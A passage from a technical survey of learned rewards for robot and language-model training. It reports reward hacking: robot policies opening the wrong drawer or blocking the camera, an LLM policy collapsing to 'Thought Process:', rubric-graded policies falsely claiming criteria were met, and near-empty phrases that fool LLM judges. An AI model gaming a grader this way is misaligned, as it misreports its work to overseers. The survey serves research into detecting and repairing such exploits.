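The camera view also matters a lot. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a simulated robot had closed a faucet. It answered correctly 42% of the time from the current image alone, and every time when it also received reference images. In a related test, the model recognised all the successes in which the arm's pose resembled an expert's, but only 20% of those with a different pose, which a policy in training often produces.

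New laboratories cause a similar drop. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a success detector whose accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, is 95.2% on a familiar type of robot and 78.2% on recordings from unfamiliar robots and laboratories. The model it was adapted from scored 79.4% on the same unfamiliar recordings, so the robot training had not helped there. Chen did not train a policy on the detector's outputs.

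Liang, Lin and colleagues found that none of the 27 evaluators they tested signalled when the decisive camera view was missing. A robot hand that blocks the camera, as a simulated one did nine years earlier, could therefore still earn a confident score.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rewards from Robometer or RoboReward and measured success separately. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer doesn't reach that mark and the upper one opens more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measures both distances, while the reward model receives only the instruction and eight camera frames.

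The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-drawer failure in 14.1%. In five runs, Luo and colleagues trained it using Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was done as the reward. Five control runs differed only in the reward, which was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run lasted 5,040 attempts, and they tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

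They also trained three runs on RoboReward 8B and three on the method that Robometer's developers recommend. That method rewards progress at each step and ends the attempt when the success probability passes 0.6. The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
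| Robometer, recommended method | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True completion (control) | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All three learned rewards made the robot better at its task but much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The control improved success at least as much, and its change in wrong-drawer failures was within error of zero. Since the policy, task and training algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in any control run. Three more runs of each kind, on another machine, gave a similar result.

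The recommended method has another weakness on this task. In a related set of drawer attempts, its test for ending an attempt fired on 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm and a real cabinet built to the same dimensions, with no further training. The starting policy, the Robometer policies and the control policies each had 120 trials. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 10.0% with the control policies and 24.2% with the Robometer policies. The 95% interval for the difference between the Robometer and control policies is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that the Robometer policies failed this way more often, but how much more often is uncertain. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials, the control policies in 20.0% and the Robometer policies in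 17.5%, though the smaller gain from Robometer could be due to chance.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training on a reward model, engineers usually check whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, but 0.539, close to guessing, when the only failures counted were wrong-drawer ones.

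The first number contains the second. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-drawer failures and $N$ all other failures, and let $\lambda$ be the share of failures that are wrong-drawer failures. Picking a random failure means picking from $W$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $N$ otherwise, so

$$A_{S,\text{all failures}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}.$$

The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of these were wrong-drawer failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. The arm achieved little in most of the other failures, which Robometer usually scored below successes, with an AUROC of .914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, $0.17 \times .539 + 0.83 \times .914 = .850$. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, $A_{S,W}$ would have been zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

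When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its score reflected whether the robot had opened a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but those instructions came from other tasks, which will often differ in far more than which of two similar drawers to open. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

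A second common check is whether true success rises during training. Here it rose from 17% to 27%, so someone who watched only the success rate would have had no reason to stop.

### Why success and the wrong act rise together

The explanation comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If $r(x)$ is the reward model's score for an attempt $x$, training with starting policy $\pi_0$ and penalty weight $\beta$ looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

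$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the first equation cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

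$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The formula gives the new share of each kind of outcome. In this example, the scores are invented and the starting shares are close to those in the drawer task. Successes score 0.80, wrong-drawer failures 0.75 and other failures 0.20, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

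| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Factor $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | .80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | .75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | .20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, yet wrong-drawer failures nearly double. They replace some of the other failures, which are common and get low scores.

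When $\beta$ is large, the reward has a weak effect and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The share of attempts ending in an outcome with average score $\bar r_c$ is then multiplied by about $1 + (\bar r_c - \bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the average score of all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average, even if it scores lower than success. In the example, the average is .38, so an outcome that scores .75 is far above it. Shapira and colleagues derived the same condition for sycophancy in chatbots.

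Robometer's real scores for the starting policy fit this pattern, averaging .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-drawer failures and .32 overall. In another set of five runs, from a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

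Stronger optimisation makes the order of the top two scores matter. The next table continues the invented example with smaller values of $\beta$, first with the same scores as above and then with the scores for success and the wrong drawer swapped.

| $\beta$ | Success, wrong drawer (success scores .80) | Success, wrong drawer (wrong drawer scores .80) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17%, 14% | 17%, 14% |
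| 0.5 | 34%, 25% | 31%, 28% |
| 0.05 | 77%, 23% | 31%, 69% |
| 0.02 | 94%, 6% | 9%, 91% |

If success scores highest, strong enough optimisation eventually removes the wrong act. If the wrong act scores highest, success rises at first and then collapses, as in the over-optimisation curves for language models. At $\beta = 0.5$ the two cases look almost the same, so an engineer can't tell from an early rise in success which case it is.

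Luo and colleagues also observed the collapse. In a more restricted set-up, they froze the robot's policy network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns, which the network turns into movements. The reward model already scored the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures higher than its successes. In two runs with one of the training algorithms, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in the first run and from 14 to 53 in the second. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

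A heavier KL penalty delays the problem rather than fixing it, because wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every point Luo and colleagues measured in the main experiments. It also reduces the gain in success.

### Predicting the failure before training

Engineers can apply the rule before training because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. They run that policy, have a person or a simulator label each attempt, score the attempts with the reward model and compare the average scores of the different outcomes. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these studies, about a tenth or less of one training run.

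Which attempts these failures would replace depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the overall average. Luo and colleagues also tested a stacking task, in which the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, not its colour, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one and should be compared with it.

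Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the decoy was in that position. They then did three training runs for each of three arrangements.

| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
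|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red in some attempts, blue in others | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the third arrangement, the blue decoy was different enough that the cube's identity affected the score more than its position did. The policy had to choose one position for both decoys, and on balance the red cube's position scored higher.

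Success rose to more than 80% in the second and third arrangements. In the second, however, the correct cube happened to be in the position that Robometer tended to reward. An engineer who tested only that arrangement would have wrongly concluded that the reward model could tell the cubes apart. Swapping the two cubes would have produced a robot that usually stacked the wrong one.

The check was right in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. They also applied it to videos of the starting policy on the physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures scored .59 on average, compared with .34 for successes and .10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning. The nine studies cover only two tasks, and several share a starting policy. Someone also has to name the failure in advance, because the check compares the scores of labelled outcomes.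 It can't detect an exploit that the starting policy never produces, such as a new way of blocking the camera.

### Putting the other objects back

When the robot opens the wrong drawer, its score comes from moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues propose removing that movement from the images. After each attempt, their program copies the simulator's state, returns every unnamed object to its original position, renders the frames again and gives them to the same reward model. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer where it started and the middle one still shut. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while successful attempts kept nearly all of their score.

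Three training runs on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as the control. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the earlier Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

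Simpler fixes did not work. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back left the problem in place, so the improvement came from the reset. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too. They then tried subtracting the score an attempt received under an instruction naming the wrong drawer, but wrong-drawer failures still scored higher than successes.

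A small success classifier, trained on 384 drawer attempts with outcome labels from the simulator, did work as a reward. Across six policies trained on its output, success rose by 15.8 points on average, with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. But the classifier needs labels for each new task, which a general-purpose reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

The re-rendering repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator whose objects the program can move and a list of the objects that the instruction names. Resetting objects is harder in a photograph of a real kitchen. This difficulty did not affect the physical-arm results because all the training took place in a simulated scene that closely matched the real cabinet.

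The method also assumes that unnamed objects don't matter. That is false if the robot has to move a box to reach the drawer, since the new frames would put the box back in the way. It is also false if the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a glass, since the new frames would show the glass upright. The drawer results may reflect this problem. Across all attempts, successful or not, the share in which the robot opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres still rose by 4.7 points. In the control, whose reward also ignored the upper drawer, that share rose by a similar 5.0 points.

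The repair also leaves errors about the named object. If a gripper in front of the lens makes the middle drawer look open, returning the upper drawer to its place does not correct that error. The repair has no obvious equivalent when a learned video model replaces the simulator, because such a model generates images and has no record of separate objects to put back.

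## Robots trained inside a learned video simulator

Luo and colleagues could put the unnamed objects back because an ordinary simulator stores every object's position. Building such a simulator for each new workshop or kitchen takes a lot of manual work, so several groups now train robots in video generated by a world model, without running the real robot. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their VizDoom agent in much the same way, and it exploited its model's mistakes. Robots trained in generated video get better at real tasks, but the video models often show success where the real robot would fail.

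### From one camera image to a trained policy

A training attempt starts from a real camera image. The policy reads the image and an instruction and proposes a short series of movements. The video model generates the frames the camera would record during those movements. The policy reads the latest generated frames and proposes its next movements, and this repeats until the attempt ends. In Hou and colleagues' general scheme, the learned model can also supply a reward at each step and a signal that the attempt is over. In some systems, a separate evaluator supplies the reward by scoring the generated images. Either way, everything the policy learns from, apart from the starting image, comes from a learned model.

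Many of these systems update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program runs a group of attempts, often eight, from the same starting image. It then gives attempt $i$, which earned the reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and makes the actions in attempts with positive weights more likely. If four attempts out of eight succeed, each success has a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, its weight is about 2.6, so a single false success among seven failures has a strong effect on the policy.

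### A correct verdict on a false video

Suppose the robot closes its gripper a centimetre to the left of a cup. The real gripper would miss the cup, but the video model generates a video of the cup rising, because that is what happens after the gripper closes in most of its training recordings. The evaluator correctly reports that the video shows a success, and the policy learns to close the gripper in the wrong place. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the generated frames show a successful grasp but the real attempt fails.

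A better evaluator does little to help. Let $h$ be the share of failed attempts that the video model shows as successes. Let $f$ be the share of videos of failure that the evaluator passes, and $m$ the share of videos of success that it rejects. A failed attempt then earns a reward with probability

$$h(1-m) + (1-h)f.$$

If $h$ is 20% and the evaluator makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time, 23% of failed attempts are rewarded. A perfect evaluator would lower this only to 20%. If the robot really succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the video model shows those successes correctly, about two-thirds of rewards go to failures. The video model's errors also build up within an attempt, because the policy responds to the generated frames. If the video wrongly shows the gripper grasping a cup, the policy goes on to carry a cup that the real gripper would not be holding.

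Video models often predict success for actions that fail. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, the robot failed to lift a milk carton but the generated video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes this mistake to training data that consists mostly of successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions for a physical arm moving a cup, including 30 predictions for action sequences that had failed on the real arm. When the model was trained only on successful demonstrations, the predicted images in 27 of those 30 were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

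### World-VLA-Loop and the problem of near-misses

The hardest failures to predict are near-misses, in which a small error in the gripper's position makes the attempt fail, and most robot datasets contain few of them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore built a dataset of both successes and near-misses for *World-VLA-Loop*. They started with Cosmos-Predict 2, a video model from NVIDIA, and trained it on 35,000 recordings of 23 tasks in an ordinary simulator. They then adapted it to each new task with about 50 successes and 50 near-misses.

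Their model also predicts success itself, using the same internal numbers from which it generates the frames. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted success signal at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the correct one. The first term penalises wrong frames and the second penalises wrong success signals, with a weight $\lambda$. A generated attempt counts as a success if the signal exceeds 0.9.

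Liu and colleagues tested these choices by giving recorded actions to different versions of the model and checking whether each generated video ended in the same outcome as the recording. Removing either the near-misses or the success signal made the videos much less accurate.

| Version of the model | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real robot, cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without near-misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |
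| Without the success signal | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Full model | 92% | 90% | 90% |

The success signal was also more accurate than a general vision-language model that judged the same generated frames. On the second simulated task, the signal matched the true outcome 90% of the time, compared with 58% for the general model. But the same network produces both the signal and the frames, so the signal is likely to be wrong when the video is wrong and can't serve as an independent check.

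After training the policy in the video model, Liu and colleagues ran it on the real robot, added the new successes and near-misses to the dataset and retrained the video model. For the second round, they went back to the original policy, which had learned by imitation, and trained it in the improved model. In 30 real trials per task, the robot's successes at placing a cup on a plate rose from 4 to 11 after one round and 15 after two. Its successes at pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 8 to 12 and then 16.

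Across both tasks, the rise from 12 to 31 successes in 60 trials is too large to put down to chance, but the rise from 23 to 31 between the two rounds could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues do report that the robot's behaviour changed between the rounds. The policy from the first round sometimes moved in front of the cube, a form of reward hacking that worked because the video model predicted this movement badly. With the new recordings in the dataset, the next policy moved more precisely.

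Altered demonstrations may be more useful for this repair than new recordings of the policy. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed the actions partway through and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. They then trained a model to predict how likely an attempt is to succeed, using either these failures or an equal number of new failures by a policy. The model's average predictions for successful and failing actions differed by 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations, compared with 0.014 after training on the policy's failures. The altered demonstrations show how different actions from the same starting point lead to different outcomes. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy inside the repaired model, so they don't show whether the larger difference produces a better robot.

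They also warn against judging a repair only by how rarely the model predicts success for failing actions. On one set of tasks, their repaired model made that mistake 2.5% of the time but predicted failure for 99% of the actions that succeeded.

### WoVR: shorter predictions and retraining

In *WoVR*, Jiang and colleagues use a separate image classifier as the evaluator and focus on keeping the video accurate. Small errors accumulate when a model generates each set of frames from its own earlier output, and objects can drift or disappear. To limit this, *WoVR* gives the video model the first real image at every step as a fixed reference for the scene's layout. It also starts some attempts from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the robot usually fails, so fewer generated frames come before that point. Partway through training, the team records the improved policy and retrains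 the video model on those recordings.

On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, the method raised a policy's average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. The policy had started with one demonstration per task. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a fixed video model, reached 50.9%, and training directly in LIBERO reached 44.6%. Each method had 2,500 attempts in LIBERO for each group of ten tasks, but the two that used video models could generate many more attempts from that data.

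Further tests on two of the four task groups separate the effects of the components.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% |
| Fixed video model, 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| Fixed video model, 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| Retrained video model, every attempt generated from the beginning | 79.7% |
| Full method | 82.5% |

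Adding 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised success by 1.7 points, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy raised it by 6.7. Retraining the model therefore helps mainly because the new data shows what the current policy does. Still, most of the total gain did not require retraining.

Before the retraining, success inside the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The two agreed better afterwards.

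### WoVR+: long tasks in short pieces

Long tasks make drift worse. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to pack a phone, which takes about 700 control steps. The robot positions the base of the box, puts the phone in, turns the lid and passes it between its hands, and closes the box. The original policy completed the second stage in half of its trials and the third in 70% of the trials that reached it, so only 35% of trials reached the last stage. Attempts that start at the beginning therefore give the policy little practice at closing the box. By that stage, the video model had also generated hundreds of frames from its own output, and it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded.

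*WoVR+* starts an equal number of attempts at each of the task's four stages, using recorded images, and rewards the policy for completing that stage. This raised success on the real robot from 30% to 75% of 20 trials. Training from the beginning of the task reached 50% with a single reward at the end and 55% with a reward for each stage. When Zhou and colleagues instead started attempts at each stage in proportion to how often full attempts reached it, success fell to 20%, and the robot closed the box in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached that stage. With 20 trials each, chance could explain the difference between 75% and 55%, but not between 75% and 20%. The method requires people to mark where each stage begins and engineers to train an evaluator for each stage.

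*WoVR+* also changes how the policy explores. A policy in training tries random variations on its movements. Independent variations at every step make the arm jitter, which makes the video model's predictions worse, so *WoVR+* applies one random shift to a whole series of movements. On a simulated bottle task, training with the shared shift raised the policy's success rate from 79% to 93%, while training with independent variations lowered it to 77%.

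### HaWMPO: giving less weight to doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model fixed and train another network to estimate how unreliable each generated clip is. To make training examples, they generated clips from recorded actions and compared them with the real recordings on image features, depth and motion, and also scored their picture quality. The network learned to predict the combined result without access to the real recording. If its score for a clip is $H$, between 0 and 1, the reward $R$ becomes

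$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount.

On 50 clips that people had checked, the network separated wrong clips from accurate ones with an AUROC of 0.94. Picture quality alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing, because the clips that looked better were more often wrong.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the discount raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 60.9% to 63.7%, compared with 48.7% for the original policy. Success rose from 69.2% to 77.2% on tasks about spatial arrangement and from 49.6% to 52.2% on tasks with varied objects, but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on tasks with varied goals. A stronger discount, with $\alpha = 1$, raised success on the varied-goal tasks to 66.2%. On the varied-object tasks, success without the discount reached 54.2% after 120 updates, then fell to 49.6% after 200, which could reflect either over-optimisation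 or noise.

GRPO weakens the discount. If only one attempt in a group of eight earns a reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the reward's size, so the attempt's weight stays at 2.6 however unreliable the clip is. If two attempts earn a reward, a real success with $H = 0.1$ and a false one with $H = 0.9$, their weights with $\alpha = 0.3$ are about 2.0 and 1.4, instead of 1.7 each without the discount. Training still reinforces the false success, but less strongly. Retraining the video model can remove the false success altogether.

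It is hard to say which method works better. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with their own reproduction of WoVR without retraining, which scored 49.6% on the tasks with varied objects. Jiang and colleagues report 77.2% on those tasks for their version without retraining. The two set-ups must differ in other ways, so the two papers' numbers can't be compared directly.

### Evidence from physical robots

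The table gives average success on physical robots before and after training in generated video.

| Method and robot | Tasks | Trials per policy | Before | After | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-VLA-Loop, Franka arm | 2 | 60 | 20.0% | 51.7% | – |
| WoVR, Franka arm | 3 | 90 | 51.1% | 80.0% | 64.5% (WMPO) |
| WoVR, Piper arm | 3 | 90 | 15.5% | 28.9% | 18.9% (WMPO) |
| WoVR+, ARX-5 arms | 6 | 120 | 39.2% | 55.8% | – |
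| HaWMPO, G1 robot | 2 | 40 | 67.5% | 80.0% | 72.5% (WoVR) |

Most of these gains are too large to be luck, so policies can learn skills in generated video that work on real objects. HaWMPO's gain could be luck, since it was only five more successes in 40 trials. Gains were smaller on the Piper arm, which has less precise control, than on the Franka. Gains can also be small in simulation. In *DexWAC*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in predicted images and raised its average success on eight simulated tasks from 65.5% to 67.8%.

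There is also evidence from real robots that the video model's accuracy limits what the policy learns. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two video models using the same starting policy and equal amounts of data and training. Policies trained with the model designed to follow actions more closely scored 12 to 24 points higher on four real tasks, with 25 trials per task. On one of those tasks, packing a box, training with the other model produced no improvement.

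Zhou and colleagues checked whether success rates inside their video model match those on the real robot. Across six combinations of task and policy, with 120 attempts each in the model and in reality, the correlation was 0.97. They made this check before using the model for reinforcement learning, and policies trained to score well in the model would be a harder test.

Most tests that remove one component took place in simulation, where the video model learns to imitate another computer program. They don't show how much retraining or a fixed reference image contributes on a physical arm, where objects slip and cameras and motors are less exact. The physical results are mainly success rates, so they don't show whether a particular kind of failure became more common, as opening the wrong drawer did in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Training was also short, at 20 to 40 updates for World-VLA-Loop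 and 50 for the six WoVR+ tasks, so it is unclear whether success on physical robots would eventually fall with more training.

### Training the video model against a learned score

Developers can also train the video model itself to earn high scores from an evaluator. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, did this with two general evaluators of generated video. Training hardly improved the videos, and some scored well even though they showed a failed task. In these videos, blur or an obstacle hid the mistake, almost nothing moved, the background was simplified, or physically impossible events occurred.

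Li and colleagues then built a stricter evaluator. A vision-language model first describes the video without access to the instruction, so it is less likely to report an intended action as one the robot performed. The system then checks the description against a list of task requirements. A final rule sets the reward to zero if the task failed or if the video doesn't show an essential step, however good the images look. On 60 clips that showed failures or hid the outcome, this rule cut the number that earned a reward from 48 to 0. The team had used these clips while developing the evaluator, and an automatic process had labeled them, so the error rate on new videos may be higher.

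Training three video models against the new evaluator raised their overall scores on a robotics benchmark by 1.2 to 1.8 points out of 100. Li and colleagues did not train a robot in the resulting models. The models generate a video from a starting image and a task description, so rewarding them for showing the task completed makes sense. But a simulator for training robots has to show failure whenever the robot's actions would fail, and rewarding it for videos of success could make its predictions even more optimistic.

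## Language models that judge whether a task was done

When an agent's work is text, such as an answer, a report or a record of clicks on a website, another language model can judge whether the task was done, and developers use its verdict as the reward. The judge can follow a written standard, such as a correct answer or a list of criteria, whereas a reward model fitted to human comparisons has to learn its standard from them. Training against judges has improved language models on tasks that no program can check. In one run, though, the model being trained learned to reply "Thought Process:" to almost every question, and the judge marked about 90% of its answers correct.

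### Why developers use a judge

A program can check that 12 equals 12, but it has trouble recognizing a correct answer written in different words or notation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to have a language model judge the answer. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs YES (a reward of 1) if the response matches the reference or NO (a reward of 0) if it doesn't.

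Language models that judge answers are usually tested on answers whose correctness people have checked. On one such set, VerifyBench, Alibaba's open language model Qwen2.5-72B gave the right verdict 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule-based program.

### How one training run collapsed

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step."

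The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01. Suppose the starting policy wrote a bare opening phrase once in 1,000 answers (an invented figure). Writing it every time would produce a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, about 6.9, and reduce the reward by about 0.07. If real answers passed half the time and the phrase passed 90% of the time, switching to the phrase would raise the average reward by 0.4 before the penalty. The policy also had many chances to produce the phrase, because the run sampled four answers per question, or 120,000 in all. None of this requires the policy to seek the grade itself, a possibility that matters more for the diamond-maximising agent discussed later.

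### Which near-empty answers pass

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They paired each answer with every question in five test sets, three on mathematics and two on general reasoning, and any answer a judge accepted was a false positive.

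The table also gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The last two judges are specially trained.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
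| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

How often a judge agreed with people did not reliably predict how often it made these errors. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than Qwen2.5-7B did, but passed near-empty answers five times as often. Ordinary test answers almost never consist of a single colon, so a judge's accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it will treat one. Error rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet passed a blank space as the answer to 58% of the questions in one mathematics set and to none in one of the general sets.

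Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. Some evidence supports this. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on one set of general questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

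Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was unreliable. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51% to 5% on one general set but raised it from 88% to 96% on school arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on school arithmetic rose from 13% to 88%.

### How far training repaired the judge

To build a better judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing examples of judged answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. A typical one was a statement that the mode, median and average had to be found. None of the ten test answers appeared among these new examples. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B.

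The new judge passed almost none of the near-empty answers and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and learned from the 160,000 examples alone, cut the average rate of passing near-empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added sentences mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

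These tests used a fixed list of answers. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge, which would have been a harder test. They searched for similar phrases and quickly found new ones that fooled GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the school arithmetic questions. They also warn that phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked it, might fool judges.

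### Lists of criteria

Many tasks have no reference answer. For these, developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and a judge decides which criteria the response meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise, a common reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

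Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for naming the side effects and −2 for recommending an unsafe combination of drugs. A response that names the side effects but omits the dose earns 3 points, plus 2 for not recommending an unsafe combination, out of a possible 10. Its score is $(3+2)/10 = 0.5$.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that learned to earn high scores by claiming that their responses met the criteria. When a judge regraded a set of responses with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Inflated scores can also stall training. At one stage, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41% of cases. GRPO only compares responses within a group, so the policy learns nothing from the rubric score when every response in the group has the same one.

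*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits the bias, which may favour answers that are long or flattering, or that assert their own correctness.

### Better judges and incomplete lists

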